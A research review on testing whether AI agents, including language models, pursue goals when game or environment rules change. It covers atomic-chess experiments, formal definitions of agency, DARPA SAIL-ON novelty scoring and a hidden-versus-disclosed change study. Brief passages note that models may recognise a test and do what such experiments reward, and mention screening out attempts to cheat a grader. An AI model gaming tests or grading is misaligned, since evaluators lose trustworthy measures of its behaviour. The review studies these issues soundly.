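Co and Konuganti collected 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. Half came from ordinary games and half from atomic games on Lichess, a chess website. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose moves in the same positions under both sets of rules, and the system prompt gave the atomic rule word for word. On average, their moves reduced the player's chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rule as under ordinary rules.

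In some runs, the model worked out in its reasoning that a move was bad under the atomic rule and then played it anyway. Co and Konuganti call this "unpropagated refutation". Stuss and colleagues found something similar in patients with frontal lobe damage, who could name the sorting rules but still failed to use them.

The models were using the announcement. In a companion paper, *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti report that performance collapsed when they removed the rule from the prompt. More reasoning effort narrowed the gap between the two games but didn't close it.

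The headline figure calls for caution because the multiples alone don't show how large the losses were, and 4.6 times a small loss may still be small. Co and Konuganti also chose positions in which ordinary chess habits do the most damage. The effect was hidden in unfiltered positions, which makes it less likely that the models were simply bad at atomic chess in general. But the selected positions may also be unusually sharp ones in which any mistake does serious damage. Counting how often the wrong move was the best move in ordinary chess would help to separate habit from difficulty.

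The result both weakens and supports the sceptic's case. If capable models can read a rule, understand it and still play against it, success after an announcement isn't automatic, and an agent that finds the right move in these positions has overcome a strong habit. But success shows only that, because a system that follows its prompt very closely would also find the move, whether or not it had a goal.

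Failure is also hard to interpret. If a model predicts in its written reasoning that a move will lose and plays it anyway, it is not pursuing the win in that instance, assuming the reasoning reflects what determined the move. If it doesn't, that prediction may not have influenced the choice, and the model may have miscalculated.

An announcement tests much less when it agrees with what a model already believes. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered at least 90 per cent of questions correctly when the context reinforced their prior knowledge. On the grid, an example would be an announcement that each door now opens with the key of its own colour, because a model would probably have tried that key without reading the announcement.

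### What an announcement gives away

People usually mention things for a reason, so if the prompt brings up the blue key, an agent can guess that the key matters and fetch it without thinking about the door. The statement of fact then works as an instruction. Something similar may happen when models are asked to think step by step, which Wu and colleagues found sometimes made them worse at easy tasks. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models took the request as a sign that the task was hard.

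Text that has no bearing on the best move can still change a model's decision. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on positions from the board game Ludo, Qwen-Plus changed its decision 33 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned an earlier conflict with another player, though the board was the same. To know how much of this the added text caused, one would compare that rate with how often the model changes its decision when given the same prompt twice.

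An announcement can also be a fairly clear sign that someone is testing whether the agent adapts, because a message like "The rules of this game have just changed" would be odd in the middle of an ordinary game. A model that has read about such experiments may then do what they usually reward. It could look flexible after an announcement but be much less flexible in a game where nobody points out the change.

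Disguising the game may not prevent this. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes tic-tac-toe and another well-known game in new words, without changing how they work. The models often recognised the original game from the rules alone when the disguise was mild. They did so much less often when it was heavier, but the quality of their play hardly changed. A model that can recognise a disguised game may well recognise a disguised test too, though the two aren't the same.

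Making the announcement less conspicuous is easier. The tester can surround the line about the blue key with other true statements that don't help, such as what the red key opens, so that the agent can't assume a fact is useful just because it was mentioned. Or the tester can give the agent a complete list of keys and the doors they open before the swap, then give it the list again afterwards with only the relevant entry changed. The second list contains the same information about the blue key as the announcement but doesn't single that key out. If agents succeed less often with the list than with the announcement, the difference roughly measures how much the announcement helped as a hint, although some of it may come from the extra text they had to search.

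## What formal definitions of an agent assume it knows

Several formal accounts of agency require an announcement, or some other way for the agent to learn of a change, however much the announcement reveals. Like James, they define an agent by how it responds when the world changes, and an agent can't respond to a change it has no way of knowing about.

The claim that an agent would fetch the blue key if the blue key opened the door is incomplete unless it specifies what the agent knows. It may be true of an agent that knows about the lock, but false of the same agent before anyone has told it. In William James's example, Romeo can see the wall between him and Juliet. If her family had moved house without telling him, he would have gone to the old address, but that mistake would not show that he had no goal.

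### Agents that would act differently

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper adds in brackets that someone must make the firm aware of the change.

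Kenton and colleagues express the definition as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In a simplified key-and-door game, the key the agent takes affects whether the door opens, which affects the reward. They also give each of these variables a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes.

| Variable | Mechanism | Example of a change to the mechanism |
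|---|---|---|
| Key taken | The agent's policy | The agent takes the blue key instead of the yellow one |
| Door open or shut | The lock | The blue key starts to work |
| Reward | The scoring rule | The agent earns the reward for keeping the door shut |

The key swap changes the lock. If this leads the agent to change its policy, the graph gets an arrow from the lock to the policy, and this kind of arrow indicates a possible agent.

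Further experiments test what the agent is trying to achieve. The tester can disconnect the door from the reward, so that the agent earns the same whatever happens to the door. An agent that only wanted the reward will then stop responding to changes in the lock, while one that fetches any key the prompt mentions will keep responding. The tester can also disconnect the keys from the door. If changes to the scoring rule still affect which key the agent takes, it isn't choosing the key for its effect on the reward. The agent's behaviour in these experiments is very little evidence of its goal unless it also knows about the disconnections.

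The formalism makes this requirement explicit with a distinction from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A pre-policy intervention happens before the agent selects its policy, so the agent can take it into account, while a post-policy intervention happens too late for the agent to adapt. Kenton and colleagues describe pre-policy interventions as changes the agent is aware of and post-policy interventions as changes it isn't aware of. Only pre-policy changes to the lock can produce the arrow from lock to policy, so "would adapt" in their definition means "would adapt if it knew".

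In the mathematics, the agent selects its policy again after the change. An experiment needs a way to make this happen, and Kenton and colleagues suggest repeated play. Their example is a mouse on ice that steps left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right in 90 per cent of games, so a mouse that steps right gets it 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter then moves the cheese to the left in 90 per cent of games, lets the mouse learn over repeated games, and records its policy once learning has settled, which strictly takes infinitely many games. A mouse that hasn't yet learned of the change keeps stepping right and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but that drop doesn't count against its being an agent.

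### Frozen models

Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a trained network whose weights no longer change generally isn't an agent, but the training process is. By this standard, Balloch and colleagues' PPO network wasn't an agent when it failed the key swap without further training, and its later recovery is attributable to the network and its training algorithm together.

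A language model's weights are usually frozen during a test, but the model can change its behaviour after reading one line of text. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents and note that natural language makes it easy to inform them of a change. A tester can inform a language model in the same way. Whether the model qualifies as an agent then depends on what one calls its policy.

If the policy is the whole mapping from prompts to actions, a model with frozen weights never changes its policy, so it isn't an agent no matter what it reads. If the policy is instead how the model plays under a given prompt, an announcement can change it, so the model can qualify as an agent. The second reading seems more useful, because the first would exclude anything that processes new information in a fixed way. On either reading, a frozen model that gets no announcement or feedback can't adapt, and its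 failure doesn't show what it would have done if it had known about the rule change.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes something a mechanism. When they redraw a version of the mouse example as an ordinary graph with the same causal structure but no variables labelled as mechanisms, Kenton and colleagues' method no longer finds an agent. They also object that the method gives only a yes or no answer and is hard to apply in practice.

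*Discovering Agents* partly answers the first objection. It treats a change as a change to a mechanism if it persists from game to game, but not if it occurs in a single game after learning has settled. Kenton and colleagues also accept that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. For example, the decision in a graph of a thermometer is the thermometer's blueprint if the graph includes it, and otherwise the thermometer itself.

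The reply works less well for language models because they can read about a change that lasts for one game before their first move, whereas a mouse that learns only from earlier games can't adapt to it. A test of a language model therefore has to specify separately how long a change lasts and whether the agent knows about it.

Earlier causal models of games made an intervention visible either to every player or to none. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each player see any subset of the interventions, so a tester could tell one player about the blue key without telling another. But each intervention is still either visible or invisible to a given player, so the formalism has no obvious place for a warning that the rules may change.

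### A policy for every announced change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it adapts well to many changes. They measure how well it adapts by its regret, the expected reward of the best possible policy minus the expected reward of the agent's own:

regret = E[reward | best policy] − E[reward | agent's policy]

If opening the door earns 1 point, and the best policy opens it in 90 per cent of games while the agent opens it in 70 per cent, the agent's regret is 0.2.

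Their agent receives a description of the change along with its observations. It already has a policy for each change, so it does not retrain. This makes it more like a language model with an announcement in its prompt than like the mouse.

The main theorem is that if an agent's regret is low for every change in a large family, anyone who knows its policies can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. With zero regret the model is exact, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, swapping its values, and random mixtures of these. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains that to control the reward despite disturbances, an agent must know what influences the reward, what influences those things, and so on up the causal chain.

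The proof works by finding the mixture of changes at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose the agent gets one attempt at the door, and the yellow key works in 80 per cent of games and the blue key in the rest. An observer wants to recover that 80 per cent from the agent's choices. The tester announces that they will set the lock to blue with probability *r* and otherwise leave it alone, so the yellow key now works with probability 0.8 × (1 − *r*). An agent with no regret takes the yellow key until that probability falls to one half, which happens at *r* = 0.375. The observer can then calculate 1 / (2 × (1 − 0.375)) = 0.8 from the switching point alone.

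If the agent does not switch until *r* = 0.45, its regret just before the switch is 0.12 and the observer calculates 0.91, so a small regret causes a small error in the reconstruction.

A single success shows much less, because an agent told that the lock is certainly blue will take the blue key whatever it believes about the 80 per cent. The theorem requires low regret across many announced changes, including changes to every relevant part of the environment, and rule-change tests rarely include more than a few.

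The theorem also rests on other assumptions:

- The observer knows the reward function.
- The best policy depends on the environment. If one routine were always best, an agent could get by without a causal model.
- The agent's action doesn't affect the reward by changing the environment. This fits a single guess about a lock, but not a full key-and-door game, in which the agent moves objects around. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without this restriction.
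- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable affects how much the reward varies but not its average.

### Changes nobody announces

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed, though real agents often have to find out. They argue that announced changes are strictly easier to handle, because an agent that can cope without an announcement could receive one and ignore it. Anything an agent must know to handle announced changes, it must therefore also know to handle unannounced ones. The theorem also covers an agent that infers the change, provided its regret stays low.

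This is correct, but success with announced rule changes is still not evidence of success with unannounced ones. Low regret may be impossible when changes are unannounced. Suppose exactly one of two keys works, the agent gets one attempt, and nothing it can see indicates which key to use. Regret compares the agent with a policy that suits the actual lock, so even a perfect planner will have regret of at least one half in one of the two cases, whatever its probability of choosing the yellow key.

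Later papers differ on whether the agent is told of a change. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) follows Richens and Everitt and defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, so the definition assumes the agent is told. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) covers both cases. It evaluates policies under a specified change, and when the change is unknown, the planner keeps a joint belief about the current state and which version of the environment it is in. On the grid, the planner would estimate the probability that the yellow key still works while also keeping track of where things are.

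*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves results for agents that can't observe everything. Its proofs treat prediction as a series of bets between two incompatible outcomes. Regret is the share of the best attainable success rate that the agent loses. If the better bet wins 80 per cent of the time and the agent picks the worse one 10 per cent of the time, the agent wins 74 per cent of its bets and its regret is 6/80, or 7.5 per cent.

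Suppose the yellow key works 80 per cent of the time if it worked in the last game and 20 per cent if it failed, and the two situations are equally common. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet with the same odds in both, so it will win half its bets, for an average regret of 37.5 per cent. The memory of any agent that does better must track which rule is probably in force, even if nobody has told the agent that there are two.

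This result comes closer than the others to an agent that infers a change from failed actions. But Nayebi's theorems require only the distinctions that the tests reward, and in this example one bit of memory is enough, which an agent that just follows win-stay, lose-shift already has.

### Causal models and goals

A causal model of a door's lock is equally useful to an agent whose goal is to open the door and to one whose goal is to keep it shut. Richens and Everitt prove something close to this by showing that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any reward that depends on the variables the model covers.

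*General agents contain world models* (2025), which proves a related result, compares this kind of theorem with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. These theorems derive a world model from a policy and a goal. Because the goal is an input, citing the resulting model as evidence for the goal would be circular.

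Richens and Everitt also discuss a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and editing that representation changed the predicted moves to match. The network had a usable model of the game even though it had not been trained to win.

Meeting the theorem's premise is better evidence that an agent has a goal, because an agent that keeps earning the same reward through hundreds of different changes is unlikely to be following a fixed routine. But as with any success after an announcement, the agent may just be good at understanding what it is told.

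Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent observes everything, plays optimally and generalises perfectly, and if the tester is free to design new environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. A tester who hides a rule change is deliberately breaking the first condition, that the agent observes everything.

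### Goals as predictions

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming one helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of the system's actions. In the first, the system chooses at random. In the second, it achieves a certain level of success at the proposed goal and is otherwise as random as possible, with the level set to give the best prediction. MEG is the average log probability of the system's actual actions under the second prediction minus that under the first.

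For a mouse that can go either way and heads towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the averages are −0.50 and −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always heads towards the cheese, MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. MEG falls when a goal is easy to reach by accident. On a small grid with a cliff, MEG for the best policy dropped from 37.8 to 21.4 when MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to two along each edge.

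MEG doesn't test adaptation, because it measures behaviour in the environment as it is. An agent that always takes the yellow key scores 0.69 for opening the door while that key works. After a hidden swap, the same agent never opens the door but still scores 0.69, because MEG scores consistently avoiding an outcome the same as consistently achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that adding a minus sign would distinguish the two. They also suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the original environment, but leave that to future work.

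Nearly any consistent system looks goal-directed towards its own output, so a tester applying MEG to a language model should measure the model's effect on the door instead of the text it writes. If the prompt sets the objective, the proposed goal must also refer to that instruction.

### Three agents at the same door

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two keys works in each game. One agent is told the result and takes the right key. A second is not told and gets one attempt. A third is not told either but gets two attempts, and switches keys if the first key fails.

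| Test | Told | Not told | Finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it adapt its policy? | Yes, if it chooses the key for its effect on the reward | No verdict, because it had no chance to adapt | Yes, if changing keys counts as a new policy |
| Is its regret low? | Yes | No, and it can't be | Yes, if a failed attempt costs little |
| MEG for opening the door | 0.69 | 0 | 0 for the first attempt and 0.69 for the second |

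The agent that is told nothing and has only one attempt scores zero on MEG whatever its goal, because neither key improves its chances.

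## Why an unannounced change must first be noticed

An agent that isn't told about a rule change can still learn of it from what happens in the game. But after the yellow key stops working, the agent must complete five steps before it opens the door with the blue key.

| Step | In the key-and-door game | How an agent can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the evidence | Try the yellow key after the change | It never uses that key |
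| Notice the evidence | Register that the door stayed shut | It assumes the key worked and walks into the door |
| Attribute it to a rule change | Conclude that the lock has changed | It blames chance or its own mistake |
| Identify the new rule | Work out that the blue key now opens the door | It decides that the door needs both keys |
| Replan | Fetch the blue key and use it | It can't find a route to the blue key |

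Testers want to learn about replanning, but the success rate depends on all five steps. Suppose an agent pursuing the goal gets through each of the other four steps 80 per cent of the time and then always replans. It opens the door in only 41 per cent of games and fails in the other 59 per cent. If an agent with a fixed yellow-key routine fails in 95 per cent of games, it is only about 1.6 times as likely to fail as the first agent. A failure is therefore very weak evidence that an agent is following the routine rather than pursuing the goal.

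In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe an agent that got stuck at some of these steps. The agent plays a simplified version of Minecraft, where it must collect materials and build a pogo stick while a rival does the same. In one variant, the rival became willing to trade, but only if the agent approached it. The component that watches other players never detected the change, because the rival otherwise behaved as usual.

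In another variant, the agent could no longer collect rubber from a tool called a tree tap and had to break the tap instead. The agent noticed that collecting had failed, but it searched for alternatives only when an action involved a single object, and collecting rubber involved two. It gave up except on the rare occasions when the rival happened to chop down the tree. On those occasions, the agent broke the tap to move it, found rubber in its inventory and updated its rules. Its planner had the pogo stick as an explicit goal throughout, so the lack of a goal can't explain its failures.

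An agent may also miss a change because its old plan still works. If the door no longer needs a key, an agent that fetches the yellow key as usual will get through without any evidence that the rule has changed.

### How many failures it takes

If a key can fail for other reasons, the agent has to judge how likely it is that the rule has changed. Suppose the yellow key normally fails 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because the lock sticks, and always fails after the change. Let *h* be the probability, in the agent's view, that the rule has already changed when it tries the key. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of a change after *k* failures in a row are:

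odds of a change = h / (1 − h) × 20^k

A failure is certain if the rule has changed and has a probability of 0.05 if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds that it has changed by 20. With *h* = 0.01, those odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 20 to 99 after one failure, or a probability of about 17 per cent.

| Prior probability of a change (*h*) | After one failure | After two | After three |
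|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

*h* depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability the agent assigns to the rules changing at any given step, and on how long ago the agent last saw the yellow key work. With a hazard rate of 0.001 per step, *h* is about 0.01 ten steps after the key last worked and nearly 0.1 after a hundred steps. When the key fails, the agent should therefore consider a rule change more likely if it hasn't seen the key work for a while.

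A warning that a rule may change raises *h*. If the agent takes the warning to mean a one-in-five chance of a change, a single failure makes it 83 per cent sure that the rule has changed. The agent therefore needs less evidence before it looks for another way in. One in five is only an illustration, because "may change" doesn't specify a probability and different models may interpret it differently.

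The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Chance failures are independent. If a lock that jams once stays jammed, further failures add nothing, and with *h* = 0.01 the probability of a change stays at 17 per cent.
- The agent knows how often the key fails. If a working key failed half the time, each failure would only double the odds, and with *h* = 0.01 it would take seven failures in a row to make a change more likely than not.
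- There are only two explanations, chance and a rule change. In practice, the agent may also have damaged the key or misread the map.
- The rule doesn't change between one attempt and the next.
- The agent remembers its earlier failures. If the harness shows a language model only the latest step, the model may treat every failure as the first.

In a deterministic game, a working key never fails, so an agent that thinks a rule change is possible can conclude from one failure that something has changed. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly agent that reasons this way. The agent works out what the board should look like and treats any discrepancy as a sign that the rules have changed. For example, if it meets all the conditions for an action but can't carry it out, it concludes that something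 about that action is new. A separate function then looks for the cause.

Even in a deterministic game, a language-model agent can rarely be certain that a rule has changed, because it may have made a mistake itself. Its own errors, like randomness in the game, make an unexpected result weaker evidence of a rule change.

### When trying the same key again makes sense

An agent that thinks the rule has probably changed may still do well to try the yellow key again. Suppose it is at the door, where another try takes one step, while fetching the blue key takes 20. Another try is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 20 chance of success.

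With *h* = 0.01, that chance is 79 per cent after one failure, 19 per cent after two and 1 per cent after three, so the agent should fetch the blue key after the third. By the same arithmetic, an agent with *h* = 0.001 should wait for a fourth failure, and one that has read a warning and starts at *h* = 0.2 should fetch the key after the second.

If the game ends after three attempts at the door, only the agent that read the warning will open it. All three agents have the same goal and plan equally well, but the other two use their last attempt on the yellow key because they expect rule changes to be rare. A tester would be wrong to record their failure as perseveration, because they hadn't yet received enough feedback to justify giving up the old rule.

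Switching quickly isn't necessarily a sign that an agent has a goal either. An agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift will open the changed door on its second attempt, sooner than any of the three planners. It does worse when the rules stay the same, because it makes a useless 20-step trip each time the lock sticks. A tester can expose this weakness by including games in which the yellow key sometimes fails but the rule hasn't changed. The tester can also vary how often the lock sticks, since an agent that weighs the evidence should try the key more times before giving up on it when the lock sticks often.

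### How SAIL-ON scored noticing

Noticing that something had changed was a central problem in SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme for agents that had to cope with novelty. Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, give the programme's definition of novelty as a "sudden, unannounced, and persistent change". Because the change persists, an agent that misses the first sign will usually get more evidence.

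The evaluators asked agents to report when they thought a change had occurred, and scored these reports separately from performance. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues propose counting a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reports a change after it happens and never before. A second measure is how long the agent takes to report the change.

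The paper argues that ordinary measures of accuracy would be misleading. An agent that reports a change in every game has not detected anything, and neither has an agent that never reports one. Both would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates before and after the change, but zero under the stricter definition.

The programme scored agents against a baseline agent, a strong player that does not try to adapt. Novelty reaction performance is the tested agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it. If the tested agent wins 60 per cent of games after the change and the baseline won 75 per cent before, the score is 0.8.

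That score depends partly on how the change affects the game. Pinto and colleagues call a change a bonus if it allows the best agents to do better than the baseline did before, and a hazard if it leaves even the best agents worse off. A good score after a bonus may require little adaptation, and a poor score after a hazard may be the best any agent could achieve.

Another measure partly corrects for this by comparing the tested agent with a baseline that doesn't adapt, both after the change. It divides the tested agent's performance by the sum of both agents' performances. If the tested agent wins 60 per cent of the changed games and the baseline wins 20 per cent, the score is 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the tested agent did no better than the baseline.

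### Changing the rules of Monopoly

For board games, the programme used GNOME, a simulator that Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. It lets evaluators alter Monopoly without access to the agents' code. An agent plays a series of games against three opponents that follow fixed strategies. The rules are normal at first, then change at the start of one game and stay changed for the rest of the series. The team that built the agent doesn't know when the change will happen. In one example, the rules change in game 10 of a 40-game series.

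Some changes, such as a third die, are obvious, while others, such as a biased die, are hard to detect. Suppose a die now lands on six a third of the time instead of a sixth, with the other faces equally likely. An agent that initially gives this change a 1 per cent chance would need roughly 56 rolls to consider it as likely as not, even if it knew exactly which bias to look for. Two failures with the yellow key are more than enough for an agent to reach that level of suspicion.

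Two equally noticeable changes can differ in how much they matter. In Monopoly, a player can build on a property only after buying every property of its colour. If the evaluators give Boardwalk a colour of its own, its owner can build there without also buying Park Place, which normally shares its colour. If they instead give both properties the same new colour, the board looks just as different but the strategy hardly changes.

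Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues built a Monopoly agent that outside evaluators tested in this way, with 100 games per trial. The evaluators introduced one change in one of those games and kept it for the rest. The results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) include these:

| Kind of change | Trials with correct detection | Games won |
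|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 76% |
| Positions or colour sets of properties, hard | 32% | 82% |
| New kinds of object or action, hard | 48% | 29% |
| Attributes such as rents or mortgage rates, medium | 90% | 94% |

The agent detected hard changes to the board's layout in only about a third of trials but won more often than in the normal game. It more often detected hard changes involving new kinds of object or action, yet its win rate fell to 29 per cent. On these changes, the best detection rate among the competing teams was 24 per cent and the best win rate was 43 per cent, though different teams may have achieved them.

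The agent's design helps explain how it could win without reporting a change. Before each move, it estimates the value of the position that would follow, using figures such as rents and the probability of landing on each property. It can read some of these figures from the current state of the game, so if a rent doubles, it can use the new figure without concluding that the rules have changed.

The changes may also have made winning easier. A rise from 76 to 94 per cent is more than a recovery, and the three opponents used fixed strategies, so a change that weakened those strategies would have helped the agent even if it hadn't adapted. The evaluators kept the details of the changes secret, so the published results don't show which explanation is right.

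The detection rates can also miss real detections, because a trial counts as undetected if the agent raised a false alarm before the change, even if it later noticed the real one. If the change could occur in any game, some trials also left little time to notice it, since a change in game 95 affects only six games. The table compares averages across conditions, but comparing win rates between detected and undetected trials with the same change would better show whether noticing helped.

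### Succeeding without noticing

A larger test of the agent that builds pogo sticks shows the same separation between detecting a change and completing the task. Goel and colleagues report results from 864 series of games covering 288 different changes. When other players behaved differently, the basic version of their agent detected the change in 61 per cent of series and completed the task in 94 per cent of games. When fixed relationships between things changed, such as their positions, it detected 96 per cent of changes but completed the task in only 48 per cent of games.

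In one case, the rival began to collect diamonds first, which could leave none for the agent. The basic agent never noticed the change, but it did fairly well because its own plan also happened to put diamonds first. A tester who saw only that the agent had finished the pogo stick might have concluded that it had adapted to its rival.

Better detection even came with slightly worse performance. Adding a model of the other players and a component that learns new actions raised detection from 83 to 89 per cent but reduced task completion from 64 to 62 per cent. Goel and colleagues think the two components interfered with each other because other players reacted to the agent's experiments, and the agent mistook their reactions for further changes and spent more time exploring. They ran each version only once, so the two-point drop may be due to chance.

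An agent also has to decide how much of a discrepancy to ignore. HYDRA, the agent in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023), simulates its plan and measures how far the actual results differ from the simulated ones. It revises its model of the game only when the difference exceeds a threshold that its designers set by hand. The agent mistakes noise for a change if the threshold is too low and misses real changes if it is too high.

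In one task, HYDRA balances a pole on a moving cart. When the researchers roughly doubled gravity, its performance hardly fell and it did not try to revise its model. When they doubled gravity again, it tried once in 30 per cent of trials and still did nearly as well. After a further doubling, it kept revising the model, but the pole had become uncontrollable.

The same agent also plays a version of Angry Birds, where it mistook a new orange bird for an ordinary red one and carried on playing. Another of its detectors compares the game score the agent expects from a shot with the score it gets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this detector reached 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but only 0.54 for the orange bird.

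Changes that are harder to adapt to are often easier to notice, because they tend to cause a larger drop in performance. Holder and colleagues found this in a smart-home task, which isn't a game but requires a system to recognise what a resident is doing from sensor readings. Their system, OTACON, checks for a lasting shift in how improbable the readings are under its old model, but it adapts only if its performance has suffered.

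In their overview of SAIL-ON, Holder and colleagues conclude that performance after a change doesn't directly depend on detecting it accurately. They also report that identifying the kind of change didn't significantly help agents adapt. These findings may not apply to an agent that relies on the yellow key, because some of the programme's agents never depended on the detail that had changed.

### Telling the agent that something has changed

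The effect of noticing would be easier to measure if the same agent also played with an alert when the rules changed. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* describes such a condition for image and video recognition. In the "with red light" version of the test, the evaluators tell the system which image or video is the first to contain something new, but not what is new about it. In the "without red light" version, the system has to detect the change itself. The document explains the procedure but gives no results.

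*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in a set of Angry Birds tasks with changes such as inverted gravity or a magnetic ball. The evaluators tell the agent when the change arrives in the informed setting, but not in the uninformed one. All seven learning agents played in the informed setting, while the three agents with hand-written strategies played in the uninformed one, so any difference between the groups could come from the agents' designs instead of the alert.

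An alert might not have helped agents much to notice the change in these tasks. Gamage and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of tasks in which the change alters the solution, so an agent could detect the change by checking whether its old solution still worked. The agent would still have had to find out what had changed and what to do about it.

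## The same change hidden and disclosed

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested the same agents on the same change, both hidden and disclosed. This matched comparison avoids NovPhy's problem of having different agents in each condition. The agents did command-line jobs, such as starting a server or repairing a software installer, rather than playing games.

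### Three versions of a task

Each task has an instruction, an environment (an isolated computer system with its own files and programs) and a grader (a script that checks whether the agent has done the job). The job and the grader stay the same in all three versions.

| Version | Instruction | Environment | In the key-and-door game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | The yellow key works |
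| Hidden | Original | Changed | The yellow key has stopped working, and the prompt doesn't mention it |
| Disclosed | Original plus a note on the change | Changed | The yellow key has stopped working, and the prompt mentions it |

A language model wrote the notes, which are two to six sentences long. It was told to describe what was unusual about the environment but never to suggest a fix, another tool or a workaround. Such a note can fall slightly short of stating the new rule. In the key-and-door game, it would mention the yellow key but not the blue one.

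In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, which agents usually do with the nohup command. In the changed environment, a script intercepts that command and blocks the launch, but the agent can still start the server without nohup. In several runs, GPT-5.4-mini faced this change without a note telling it about the change. In one, it read the error log, identified nohup as the obstacle and launched the server without it. In another, it kept retrying commands that used nohup and never got the server running.

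Singh and colleagues define three quantities from an agent's success rates on the three versions:

adaptation gap = success on original − success on hidden

disclosure gain = success on disclosed − success on hidden

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of original runs, 50 per cent of hidden runs and 80 per cent of disclosed runs. The adaptation gap is 40 points, the disclosure gain is 30 points and the recovery fraction is 75 per cent. The agent loses the other 10 points even when it knows about the change, perhaps because the job now takes more steps. Many changes to a computer make the job longer, unlike the key swap, so the disclosed version is a useful check on difficulty.

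The recovery fraction is unreliable when the gap is small. If a change lowers an agent's score by only 2 points, a chance difference of 1 point in its disclosed score moves the fraction by 50 percentage points.

### Breaking an assumption without breaking the task

To find changes that break an assumption but leave the task solvable, Singh and colleagues built a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which starts from successful runs and looks for something they relied on. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, does nearly all the work:

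1. It attempts the original task eight times. The task stays in the pool if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It lists the assumptions behind those attempts, such as which tools exist, which folders the agent can write to and how a command behaves.
3. It designs a change that breaks one assumption, then writes the changed environment and an adapted solution.
4. The pipeline runs both solutions in the changed environment. The adapted one has to pass and the original one has to fail.
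5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt has to succeed, every success has to show the agent dealing with the change, and no attempt may try to cheat the grader.

The fourth step ensures that the original reference solution no longer works. Other models could still have used methods that avoided the changed component, as some SAIL-ON agents did, but this was rare. Across all models and task sets, agents interacted with the changed component in 91 to 99 per cent of hidden runs, and at most 2.7 per cent of successful runs avoided it.

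The design and the formulas would work equally well for a game. The percentages are harder to apply to one, partly because the environment has already changed when a run begins. The agent has never practised the old method there and expects it to work only because of what the model learned in training, much as a player new to a game might assume that a yellow key opens a yellow door. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent gives up an expectation, which may be easier than giving up a habit that has just worked 20 times in a row.

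An agent at a command line can also sometimes undo the change, whereas a player in the key-and-door game can't. In one task, a new setting stops the software installer from searching for packages, and a successful agent found the setting and deleted it.

### What the agents lost and regained

The main test set contains 140 pairs of original and changed tasks. Seven models attempted each version five times. Each attempt started afresh, so practice couldn't carry over between conditions the way it may have for the card-sorting patients.

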